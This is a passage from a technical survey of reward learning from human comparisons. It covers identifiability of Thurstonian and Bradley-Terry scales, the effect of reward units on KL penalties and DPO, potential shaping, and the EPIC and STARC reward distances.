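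Thurstone's choice of one specimen's dispersion as the unit is also a convention. In Case III, scores of 2, 1 and 0 with dispersions of 0.5, 0.5 and 3 predict the same choices as scores of 4, 2 and 0 with dispersions of 1, 1 and 6. The unit is equally arbitrary in reward models that estimate a mean and a variance for each response.

### Different correlations, same choices

When each person judges every pair, researchers can see which preferences occur together, but they still can't determine how people's feelings about the items are correlated. *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Ranking Models* (Tsai, 2000) describes all the patterns of variances and correlations that are equivalent to Case III and Case V for rankings. *Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment* (Tsai, 2003) examines the same problem for paired comparisons.

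The rule concerns the covariance matrix Σ, a table with the variance of each item's utility on the diagonal and the covariances between items elsewhere. A model with matrix Σ₁ is equivalent to any model with matrix

Σ₂ = cΣ₁ + d1′ + 1d′

Here c is a positive number, d is a column with one number for each item, 1 is a column of ones, and the prime turns a column into a row. The entry in row i and column j becomes c times its old value, plus d_i + d_j. The only restriction is that Σ₂ must remain a valid covariance matrix, specifically a positive definite one. The transformation also multiplies the mean utilities by √c and the variance of any random error in the paired judgments by c.

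The number c changes the unit. The terms with d represent anything that raises or lowers all of a person's utilities equally, such as a generous mood. Such a shift changes the variances and covariances, but it cancels out when the person compares two items.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt illustrate the rule with 57 Spanish psychology students who ranked four career areas. Case V fitted the rankings well, and more complicated models did not fit significantly better. In Case V, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. Taking c = 2 and d = (−0.2, 0.5, −0.2, 0.6) gives a very different matrix that fits equally well:

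| | Academic | Clinical | Educational | Industrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clinical | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Educational | −0.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Industrial | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The variance of the difference between two careers is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. For clinical and industrial psychology, this is 3.0 + 3.2 − 2.2 = 4. Every other pair also gives 4, compared with 2 in the original matrix. The gaps between means and the standard deviations of the differences both grow by a factor of √2, so all the predicted rankings stay the same.

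The data are therefore consistent with the students' preferences for different careers being uncorrelated, but don't establish it. The good fit of Case V also doesn't show that students disagree equally about all four careers, since in the new matrix clinical and industrial psychology have about twice the variance of the other two.

A bad fit can be more informative. When 294 students compared seven small cars, Case III fitted badly. Some version of it would have fitted if the students' feelings about the cars had been independent, so Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt rejected independence. The sizes of the covariances still had no absolute meaning. The researchers fixed the covariance between the Citroën AX and the Volkswagen Polo at 0 and estimated a covariance of 0.25 between the Citroën and the Peugeot 106. This means only that the Citroën is more strongly associated with the Peugeot than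 with the Volkswagen.

The same caution applies to the reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues, where a large variance for a response suggests that rankers may disagree about it. This interpretation relies on the Case III assumption that utilities for different responses are uncorrelated.

### How the unit changes the penalty

The unit matters whenever training balances reward against something else, such as the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model. If the penalty is a weight λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new and original models, the best policy multiplies the original odds between two responses by e^(reward gap/λ). With λ = 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 and a gap of 2 by 7.4. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling the reward.

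Replacing the casual ranker with the careful one therefore halves the effective penalty. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds between the two routes grow by a factor of about 22,000 with the casual ranker's rewards and about 485 million with the careful ranker's. A developer who tunes the penalty by trial and error compensates for the unit, but may need to retune it for rankers with a different amount of noise.

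DPO, which needs no separate reward model, combines the two quantities in one setting. It minimises the loss

log(1 + e^(−βΔ))

where Δ is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred response. Developers commonly treat β as the penalty weight. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that β is the penalty weight divided by the ranker's noise. A weight of 0.1 with noise of 1 gives the same β as a weight of 0.2 with noise of 2, and the comparisons cannot distinguish them.

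β also affects how fast the model learns. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ has size β/(1 + e^(βΔ)), which is β/2 at the start of training. A smaller β should allow the model to drift further, but it also makes each update smaller. In Kruzhilov's experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, the model drifted most at an intermediate β. The final divergence was 0.83 per token with β = 0.002 and 0.54 with β = 0.01, while the smallest values left the model close to where it started.

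Kruzhilov explains this by supposing that training effectively stops when the slope falls below some tolerance t. If β is at most 2t, the model never starts learning. Otherwise, training stops when Δ reaches log(β/t − 1)/β, which is largest when β is about 4.6t.

The loss also doesn't show how far a model has moved, because it depends only on the product βΔ. Kruzhilov compared two training runs, one with twice the β and half the learning rate of the other. Their losses on held-out comparisons were nearly identical, but their drift differed by a factor of about 3. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, differed by about 14 percentage points. On another dataset, the drift differed by a factor of about 10.

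Kruzhilov divides the loss by β and subtracts a constant. This leaves the best policy unchanged, but β no longer scales the updates, and runs with different drift have visibly different losses. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that the new loss improves performance, and a comparison over eight pairs of runs found no significant difference. Although β is now separate from the learning rate, it still combines the penalty weight with the ranker's noise.

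### Adding rewards and comparing prompts

Adding rewards from different sources requires a common unit. Suppose one group of rankers judges helpfulness with a noise of 1, and another judges safety with a noise of 2. Response A is more helpful than B by 1 unit, and B is safer than A by 1 unit. Each fit measures rewards in units of its own group's noise, so the helpfulness fit gives A an advantage of 1 and the safety fit gives B an advantage of 0.5. The sum favors A, although the true advantages cancel out.

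Rescaling each reward to a standard deviation of 1, as Christiano and colleagues did with a single reward, would not solve this problem, because the unit would then depend on the spread of rewards in whatever sample the developer used. If nearly all the sampled responses are safe, rescaling magnifies trivial differences in safety.

Rewards are similarly hard to compare across prompts, because each prompt's responses have their own arbitrary zero. A developer might want a chatbot to pass a question to a person whenever its best answer has a reward below 0, but adding 10 to the reward of every answer to one prompt would not change the reward model's fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends evaluating reward models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, their calibration and the behaviour they produce, rather than treating raw scores as absolute utilities.

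The unit can also vary between prompts, because rankers may be more erratic when a prompt is vague. With noise of 2 on a vague prompt and 0.5 on a clear one, a true gap of 1 becomes a fitted gap of 0.5 on the vague prompt and 2 on the clear one. At a penalty weight of 1, training then multiplies the odds of the better trajectory over the worse by 1.6 on the vague prompt and 7.4 on the clear one.

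Khorasani and colleagues try to correct for this by giving each prompt its own scale, using annotators' labels for how strongly they prefer a response. Each label corresponds to a margin, a fixed number that the reward gap should exceed. Their main version subtracts the margin from the gap and divides the result by the prompt's scale.

They proved exactly when known margins determine this scale. Suppose two comparisons of the same two responses have margins of 1 and 2. The model's inputs are then (gap − 1)/q and (gap − 2)/q. Subtracting the second from the first removes the unknown gap and leaves 1/q, which determines the scale. With a single comparison, any scale can produce the same input if the gap changes to match. In general, the scale is undetermined if one can assign each response a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared.

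The theorem assumes the model's inputs are known, but real data contain only choices and strength labels. Most prompts in the training data also have only one distinct pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues therefore train a small network to predict the scale from features of the prompt. They limit the scale to between 0.5 and 2 and do not assume that it equals the annotators' noise, since it may also reflect errors in the models used to fit it.

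On two sets of prompts, the full method won 68 and 65 percent of comparisons with standard DPO, according to another reward model. The method also uses margins and corrects for response length, so these win rates do not measure the prompt scale's contribution separately.

### Two thresholds as anchors

An external reference can fix both the zero and the unit. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, add two questions about each response: whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t_1, and whether it exceeds a high threshold t_2. In their model, the momentary utility of a response is normal with mean r and standard deviation s. The proportions of judgments that place it above each threshold therefore give two normal deviates, z_1 = (r − t_1)/s and z_2 = (r − t_2)/s. Solving for the two unknowns gives

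s = (t_2 − t_1) / (z_1 − z_2)

r = t_1 + s z_1

For example, with the thresholds set at 0 and 1, a response that exceeds the low threshold 84 percent of the time and the high one 50 percent of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. If it exceeded the low threshold only 69 percent of the time, the mean would still be 1, but the standard deviation would be about 2. The unit is now the distance between the thresholds instead of the ranker's noise.

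A single threshold would fix a point on the scale but not the unit, because multiplying every standard deviation and every distance from that point by the same number would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from AI judges. The table shows some results for a 3-billion-parameter model with anchor labels from one of these judges, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. RewardBench and PPE-P are benchmarks that measure how often a reward model picks the better response.

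| Training data and benchmark | Bradley-Terry | Mean and variance, no anchors | Mean and variance, two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 71.7% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 79.4% | 78.7% | 83.8% |
| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 61.4% |
| PersonalLLM, PPE-P | 59.2% | 59.5% | 60.8% |

Estimating variances without anchors gave little or no benefit. Adding anchors helped in most cases, although ordinary Bradley-Terry was still the most accurate on PPE-P after training on MultiPref. The estimated means and variances were strongly correlated without anchors and less so with them. In tests with a smaller model, using half of the anchor labels preserved most of the gain in accuracy.

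It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from fixing the scale, because the models without anchors did not receive the judges' labels, which contain extra information about quality. The method also assumes that the labels and the comparisons reflect the same utility, which may be false if an AI judge and the human annotators value different things.

The proof uses the probability that a response exceeds each threshold, but in the experiments each response has one overall score and therefore one fixed pair of labels. As a result, the estimated standard deviation partly reflects how well the model can predict the judge's score. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores in each training set, so reward models trained on different datasets don't automatically share a zero or a unit.

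### Response times and the strength of preferences

Response times can also provide information about the size of a reward gap. The drift-diffusion model from cognitive psychology describes a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence that ends when it reaches one of two boundaries. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), evidence accumulates at an average rate equal to the reward gap, and the boundaries are at −1/2 and 1/2. The choice probabilities then follow the Bradley-Terry model, and

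reward gap = (P − 1/2) / average response time

where P is the probability of choosing the option that leads to the upper boundary.

This works only if the noise and the boundaries are the same for everyone. Suppose the true gap is 1, but a cautious ranker waits for twice as much evidence. This ranker chooses the better option 88 percent of the time instead of 73 percent and takes 3.3 times as long. A Bradley-Terry fit to the choices alone overestimates the gap as 2, while the formula with response times underestimates it as 0.5. One could estimate the boundaries from the choices and times together, but the result would still depend on an assumed level of noise.

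*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a loss function designed so that small errors in estimating the response-time model do not bias the learned reward. The loss doesn't protect against a model that is badly wrong, for instance because people spend most of the recorded time reading.

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann and colleagues make the weaker assumption that stronger preferences come with faster answers, or some other consistent signal, within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. The method ranks the comparisons in each group by this signal and fits a Plackett-Luce model to the ranking, using each comparison's reward gap as its score. It also adds a dummy item with a fixed score of 0 at the bottom of every ranking, which pushes the gaps to be positive. For a group with only one comparison, the loss reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

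Kaufmann and colleagues measure success by the correlation between the true and learned sizes of the gaps, which does not depend on the zero or the unit. In simulations with Bradley-Terry choices, the response-time rankings raised this correlation from 0.53 to 0.68. With choices and times from a drift-diffusion model, where the times were a noisier signal, it rose only from 0.50 to 0.56.

Response times performed poorly on MultiPref, however, perhaps because annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair of responses. Using the annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The best signal was agreement among the four people who judged each pair. It raised accuracy by 3.0 points and matched the standard method with about 30 percent fewer comparisons. This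 signal is close to Thurstone's original idea of using the frequency of disagreement to measure distance.

ResponseRank can improve estimates of the relative sizes of reward gaps, but it does not provide an external zero or unit. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. Ranking both kinds of comparison by strength could show that one poem beats another by more than one program beats another, but not whether the better poem deserves a higher reward than the better program.

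## From trajectory scores to a reward function

Reward learning has to divide each trajectory's score among its steps, and the comparisons often allow many ways of doing this. Thurstone's scale was complete once every specimen had a score, so Hevner had no reason to divide a handwriting specimen's score among its letters.

Suppose an agent can take one of two paths with two steps each, and the discount factor is 0.9. Path 1 gives a reward of 0 and then 10, so its return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Path 2 gives 4 and then 0, so its return is 4. If the rewards on path 1 were 4.5 and then 5 instead, its return would still be 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, so we can't distinguish the two reward functions by comparing the full paths.

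Comparisons of the first steps can distinguish the original rewards from the new ones. With the original rewards, the first step of path 1 is worth 0 and the first step of path 2 is worth 4, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that rankers will prefer path 1's step only 2 percent of the time. With the new rewards, the steps are worth 4.5 and 4, and the prediction rises to 62 percent.

### Potential shaping

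The change to path 1 is an example of potential shaping. Each state s receives a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the reward for taking action a in state s and landing in state s′ becomes

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. States that end a trajectory have a potential of 0. In the example, the middle state of path 1 has a potential of 5 and every other state has 0. The step into the middle state gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the step out of it loses 5. The second step's reward is discounted by 0.9, so the loss lowers the return by 4.5 and cancels the gain.

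The same cancellation happens at every state that a trajectory passes through, leaving only the potentials at its two ends. A segment of n steps from s_0 to s_n has the new return

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s_0)

For a full trajectory, the last state's term disappears because either the end state has a potential of 0 or the trajectory never ends and γⁿ shrinks towards zero. The new return is G − Φ(s_0). All trajectories from the same start state shift by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this holds in every environment, and that any other additive change to the reward alters the optimal policies for some reward function and environment.

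In the robot example, comparisons of routes that all ended at the desk could not show whether arriving was worth +5 or −50, and the robot's behaviour depended on which it was. Potential shaping can also lower the reward for arriving, but it does not change which behaviour is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, giving every state except the desk a potential of 55 reduces the reward for arriving by 55 and the reward for every other step by 5.5. A robot that stayed in the kitchen forever would also lose 5.5/(1 − 0.9) = 55 in total discounted reward, so it would have no new reason to stay there.

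Adding a constant to every reward is a form of potential shaping only if trajectories never end. If the robot's task ends at the desk and there is no discounting, adding 2 to every reward changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, so the robot can collect more reward by wandering around the kitchen. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that constant shifts are harmless only when episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. A developer who shows rankers only clips of equal length cannot learn this constant from their answers.

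### What each kind of comparison determines

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data unchanged. They assume finite numbers of states and actions, a discount factor between 0 and 1, and unlimited data about every possible trajectory or segment. They model noisy rankers with the Bradley-Terry model, dividing the difference in returns by a noise scale q.

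In the table, c is any positive number and k is any constant.

| Data | Reward functions that fit equally well |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of full trajectories | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = 0 in every start state |
| Noisy comparisons of segments | Only R |
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = k in every start state |
| Error-free order of segments | cR, and in some environments any increasing function of R that keeps zero at zero |
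| Error-free order of full trajectories | At least cR + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = k in every start state |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over full trajectories | cR + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with Φ = k in every start state |

Data also cannot determine the reward of a step that never appears in them. Segments may begin in any state, so they can include every step except those the environment makes impossible. Full trajectories also exclude steps that the agent cannot reach from any start state.

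The proof for segments compares a single step with an empty segment, which has a return of 0. If rankers prefer the step with probability P, the step's reward is q log(P/(1 − P)). For example, with q = 1, if rankers prefer the step 73 percent of the time, its reward is about 1.

Real rankers can hardly judge an empty clip, and without one, comparisons of single steps determine rewards only up to a shared constant. Comparisons of longer clips of a fixed length can leave more of the reward function undetermined. Suppose a walking robot always alternates left and right steps, every clip contains two steps, and rewards are not discounted. Adding 1 to the reward of each left step and subtracting 1 from the reward of each right step leaves every clip's total unchanged. Skalse and colleagues left the effects of limits on segment length to future work.

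For full trajectories, the proof compares every trajectory with one reference trajectory, which determines all the returns up to a shared constant. Two reward functions that give the same differences in return between full trajectories may still give different remaining returns from a state partway through a trajectory, and this difference is the state's potential. In the two-path example, the remaining return from the middle state is 10 under one reward function and 5 under the other.

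Start states must have equal potentials because rankers compare trajectories that begin in different states. When rankers compare only language-model responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own potential, so the zero point of its scores is arbitrary. If a developer treats each word of a response as a separate step, comparisons of whole responses also don't determine how to divide the reward among the words.

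Both results for noisy comparisons assume that the noise scale q is known. If it is unknown, the comparisons also leave the unit of the reward undetermined. Noisy comparisons of full trajectories then determine the reward function exactly as far as error-free preferences between lotteries do. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for several rankers of unknown reliability, where the data depend only on the product of a ranker's reliability and the difference in return. If a ranker might consistently prefer the worse trajectory (negative reliability), the data don't determine even the sign of the reward without an outside assumption.

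The results also assume that rankers judge trajectories by their returns. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that a model based on regret (how far behaviour falls short of the best available) makes the reward easier to identify.

### Why noise reveals the size of rewards

In the table, noisy comparisons determine more about the reward function than error-free ones. As Thurstone explained, when the same option wins every time, the choices show that it ranks higher but not by how much.

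Knowing the order of trajectories is not always enough to tell which of two policies is better. Suppose three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 10 under one reward function and 0, 9 and 10 under another. An error-free ranker would give the same answers under both. Suppose also that policy A always produces the middle trajectory, while policy B produces the best or the worst with equal probability. Policy B has an expected return of 5 under both reward functions. Policy A has a return of 1 under the first, so it is worse than B, and 9 under the second, so it is better.

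A noisy ranker's answers can show which gap in return is larger. If three trajectories have returns of 0, 1 and 10, and q = 1, the ranker prefers the middle trajectory to the worst 73 percent of the time and the best to the middle 99.99 percent of the time. With returns of 0, 9 and 10, the two rates swap. The choice depends only on which gap is larger, so a modest number of judgments is enough to settle it.

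Some choices require far more data. Suppose the gamble produces the best trajectory only one time in eight, and otherwise the worst. If the returns are 0, 1 and 10, the gamble's expected return is 1.25, which is higher than the sure outcome's return of 1. If the best return is 7 instead of 10, the gamble's expected return drops to 0.875, and the sure outcome is better. Telling these cases apart requires distinguishing a gap of 9 from a gap of 6 between the best trajectory and the middle one. The middle trajectory wins about one comparison in 8,100 in the first case and one in 400 in the second, so 100 judgments would usually be unanimous in both. Adding trajectories with returns between those two would help, because they split the large gap into smaller ones.

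The noise must also have the right form. If a ranker presses the wrong button 10 percent of the time in every pair, however far apart the two trajectories' scores are, the error rate can't be used to estimate the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Error-free comparisons can reveal the relative sizes of rewards if trajectories combine the same steps in different ways. In one of the paper's examples, an agent in a single state can choose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. With a discount factor of 0.9, one step of the second action and two steps of the first are both worth 1.9. If a ranker calls this comparison a tie, that determines the ratio between the two rewards. But if only one step in the environment has a nonzero reward, and that reward is positive, any positive number fits the order of the segments.

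Another way to learn the sizes of differences in return is to ask rankers about gambles. A ranker chooses between the middle trajectory for certain and a lottery that gives the best trajectory with probability p and the worst otherwise. A ranker who cares about expected return is indifferent at p = 0.1 when the returns are 0, 1 and 10, and at p = 0.9 when they are 0, 9 and 10. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used choices of this kind in the 1940s to define the utility of outcomes up to an origin and a unit. The method requires rankers to judge gambles by their average return, but people with cyclic preferences among lotteries, such as those Butler and Pogrebna observed, cannot be doing this.

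### Which ambiguities are harmless in the same environment

A learned reward does not need to be unique if all the candidates lead to the same behaviour. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved in 2023 that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive rescaling and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, rewards of 6 and 0 for landing in them have the same average as rewards of 3 and 3, and the agent cannot choose where it lands. Rewards for steps that can never occur can also vary freely.

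Noisy comparisons of segments or full trajectories, like preferences between lotteries, therefore contain enough information to find an optimal policy in the environment where the rankers made them. An error-free ranking of trajectories is enough if actions have certain results, because the agent can choose the highest-ranked trajectory available. It may not be enough if the results are uncertain, as the choice between the sure outcome and the gamble shows.

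Some reward changes that preserve the optimal policy can still affect training. Rescaling matters when training includes a penalty or bonus with a fixed weight. Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged even with an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for varying its actions, but it changes the rewards an agent sees early in training. In the two-path example, an agent that looked only one step ahead would choose path 2 with the original rewards and path 1 with the shaped ones. Designers use potential shaping to speed up learning, and a poorly chosen potential could presumably slow it down.

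### New dynamics and new discount factors

An environment's dynamics are the probabilities that each action leads to each next state. Developers often learn a reward function under one set of dynamics and use it under another, for example when they train a robot in simulation and then build it. S′-redistribution is then no longer harmless.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) illustrates the problem with an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to move right, it is equally likely to land directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. The other three directions work the same way. In a version of the example with slightly different numbers, one reward function gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any move that ends further left. The other gives −1 for moving straight right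 and 2 for either diagonal on the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give 0 for moving straight up or down.

Trying to move right earns an average of 1 under either reward function, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. The two are therefore equivalent on the slippery grid. If the agent no longer slips, it goes right under the first reward function and left under the second.

Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For any reward function R_1, any old and new dynamics, and any target value L(s, a) for each state and action, there is a reward function R_2 that gives the same average reward as R_1 for every action under the old dynamics, and an average of exactly L(s, a) under the new dynamics wherever the two dynamics differ. R_2 exists because the rewards for each action's possible landing states have to satisfy two linear equations, one for each average, and these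 equations are always compatible when the two probability distributions differ.

For example, suppose an action used to lead to states X and Y with equal chances, and its average reward was 0. Under the new dynamics, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. Rewards of 5 for landing in X and −5 for landing in Y keep the old average at 0 but make the new average 1, and reversing the signs makes the new average −1. If the chances change only to 51 and 49 percent, the rewards have to be 50 and −50 to have the same effect. The theorem allows arbitrarily large rewards, so even a tiny change in dynamics can invalidate the guarantee. A developer who had good reason to limit the size of rewards would have some protection against small changes.

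The theorem applies to data that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, such as comparisons of policies by average return alone. A ranker who compares individual trajectories sees where each step ended, and noisy comparisons can distinguish a straight move from a diagonal one. Trajectory comparisons are therefore a better basis than policy comparisons for transfer to new dynamics, as long as the trajectories show the landing states. Another option is to assume that rewards depend only on the state and the action, which rules out S′-redistribution. But this assumption is false if, for example, rankers care whether a robot's movement happened to spill the coffee.

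Even perfect trajectory comparisons don't determine the rewards of unreachable steps. Suppose a door is locked throughout a robot's training but open when the robot is deployed. The rankers saw no trajectory that went through the door, so the learned rewards for the room behind it depend only on how the fitted model generalises.

Potential shaping causes a similar problem when the discount factor changes. In the two-path example, a potential of −5 in the middle state changes path 1's rewards to −4.5 and 15, and its return is still 9. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.5, path 1's return under the original rewards is 5, which is higher than path 2's return of 4. Under the shaped rewards, path 1's return is −4.5 + 0.5 × 15 = 3, so the agent should take path 2. Judgments of full trajectories made with a discount factor of 0.9 cannot show whether the original or the shaped rewards are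 right.

Skalse shows that a potential of X in such a state changes the value of going there by X times the difference between the old and new discount factors. Any difference can therefore reverse the choice if X is large enough. For a discount factor of 0.89, X would have to be below −490, which a fitting procedure that penalises large rewards would be unlikely to produce. The problem also affects rewards inferred from an agent's own behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that these rewards are identifiable only up to potential shaping.

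### Comparing two reward functions with EPIC

Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor measure of how much they disagree, because potential shaping or rescaling can make two equivalent reward functions look very different. Developers often train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does, but this can also mislead. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. An agent trained on the learned reward still goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

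Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores harmless differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form that potential shaping does not affect:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and a randomly drawn action A. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for every step out of s and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting that average cancels the effect. The other terms cancel the effect of the potential of s′ and of any constant. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0, because positive rescaling doesn't change the correlation, and opposite ones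 have a distance of 1.

In a test on a small grid, the distance was 0 between a reward function that gave a reward only at the goal and a shaped version with rewards along the way. The distance between two other reward functions was 0.27, although they led to the same optimal policy when moves were deterministic. One of them had a cliff with a reward of −4 beside the shortest route. On a slippery grid, the optimal policy for that function incurred a small penalty to stay away from the cliff.

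Gleave and colleagues also compared learned reward functions with the true one in a maze. They learned the rewards from artificial data based on the true reward, then trained policies on each reward function, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives EPIC distances for steps from an agent moving at random and from a mixture of random and expert behaviour.

| Reward function | Distance, random steps | Distance, mixed steps | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
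|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to true reward values | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to trajectory comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

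The reward function fitted to comparisons worked almost as well as the true reward, and it also worked in the changed maze. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward function to defeat the method. It matches the true reward except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. A randomly moving agent rarely finds that spot, so this function's distance from the true reward, measured on random steps, is smaller than any other's, but a policy trained on it does very badly. Measuring the distance on a mixture of random and expert steps reveals the problem.

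The EPIC distance between two reward functions gives an upper limit on how much return an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other. The limit is proportional to the distance and to a number K, which measures how poorly the sampled steps cover the steps that the two optimal policies take. With evenly spread samples, K can be as large as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is 405 for a grid with nine cells and five actions. The limit is therefore often too loose to be useful on its own.

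### STARC and the limits of reward distances

EPIC does not ignore S′-redistribution, so it can report a difference between reward functions that are equivalent in the environment of interest. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that removes this difference too. One version starts from a reference policy, such as choosing actions at random, and calculates V(s), the expected return from each state under that policy. It replaces each reward with

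E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where the average is over the states S′ that the action can lead to. It then divides the result by its overall size to remove the unit, and measures the distance between the two standardised reward functions.

In the two-path example, suppose the reference policy picks each path half the time. The start state is then worth 6.5 on average under both reward functions. The middle state of path 1 is worth 10 under the original rewards and 5 under the shaped ones. The reward for the first step of path 1 becomes 0 − 6.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 2.5 under the original rewards and 4.5 − 6.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 under the shaped ones. Under both, the reward for the first step of path 2 becomes −2.5, and the reward for the second step of each path becomes 0. The two reward functions therefore have the same standard form, and the distance between them is 0.

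A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two reward functions put all policies in the same order. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also proved that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss from relying on a learned reward. Suppose the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another. The loss is the return given up by switching to the first policy, as a share of the gap in return between the best and worst policies under the true reward. This loss is at most a constant times the distance, and for at least one such pair of policies it is at least another constant times the distance. EPIC guarantees neither bound when losses are measured this way.

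In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for EPIC. Estimates for continuous environments were less accurate. In a simulation of a robot arm, a STARC distance correctly ranked four reward functions by how far they were from the true one. But the estimated distance was 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. Sampling errors can only increase the estimate, so it is more reliable for ranking reward functions than for measuring how far apart they are.

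A STARC distance also applies only to the dynamics used to calculate it. The distance between the two reward functions for the slippery grid is 0 under the slippery dynamics, but it is the maximum when the agent always moves straight. If the dynamics change, a developer who knows the new ones can recalculate the distance. EPIC's wider comparison helps a developer who does not know them, because it counts differences that might matter under other dynamics.

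Both methods need data that are often missing. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) note that a grid with 100 cells has at least 10,000 possible steps from one cell to another, but an agent that can move only to neighbouring cells can take fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's averages include steps whose rewards nobody has observed, which can distort the distance. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues say that STARC distances take little computation, but Nyanhongo and colleagues object that calculating V can take as much as training a policy, which reward distances were meant to avoid. Their own distance adds more averages to EPIC's standard form to make it less sensitive to missing steps.

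A developer also needs the true reward to judge whether a learned reward is correct. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore describes these distances as particularly suitable for datasets that include it. Without the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest using EPIC to group reward functions learned by different methods, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. But methods that share the same mistaken assumption about rankers could also form a large group.

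## Stating what a human ranker judges

A paired-comparison scale measures whatever the ranker responds to. Hevner told students to judge only the neatness and uniformity of the handwriting, and other instructions might have produced a different scale. Someone who watches two short clips of a robot may respond to where the robot is heading, how sensibly it acted, or whatever they happened to notice. Most methods for learning rewards assume instead that the ranker adds up the rewards within each clip and compares the totals.

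### Partial return and regret

The sum of the rewards along a segment is its partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a segment begins and ends. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move until it reaches its destination, five moves away. In one segment, the van makes two moves towards the destination, and in the other it makes two moves away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so a ranker who judged by partial return alone would be indifferent, but most people would probably prefer the first.

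Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. The value of a state is the highest expected return the agent can get from there onward. If actions have certain results and there is no discounting,

regret = value of the first state − (partial return + value of the last state)

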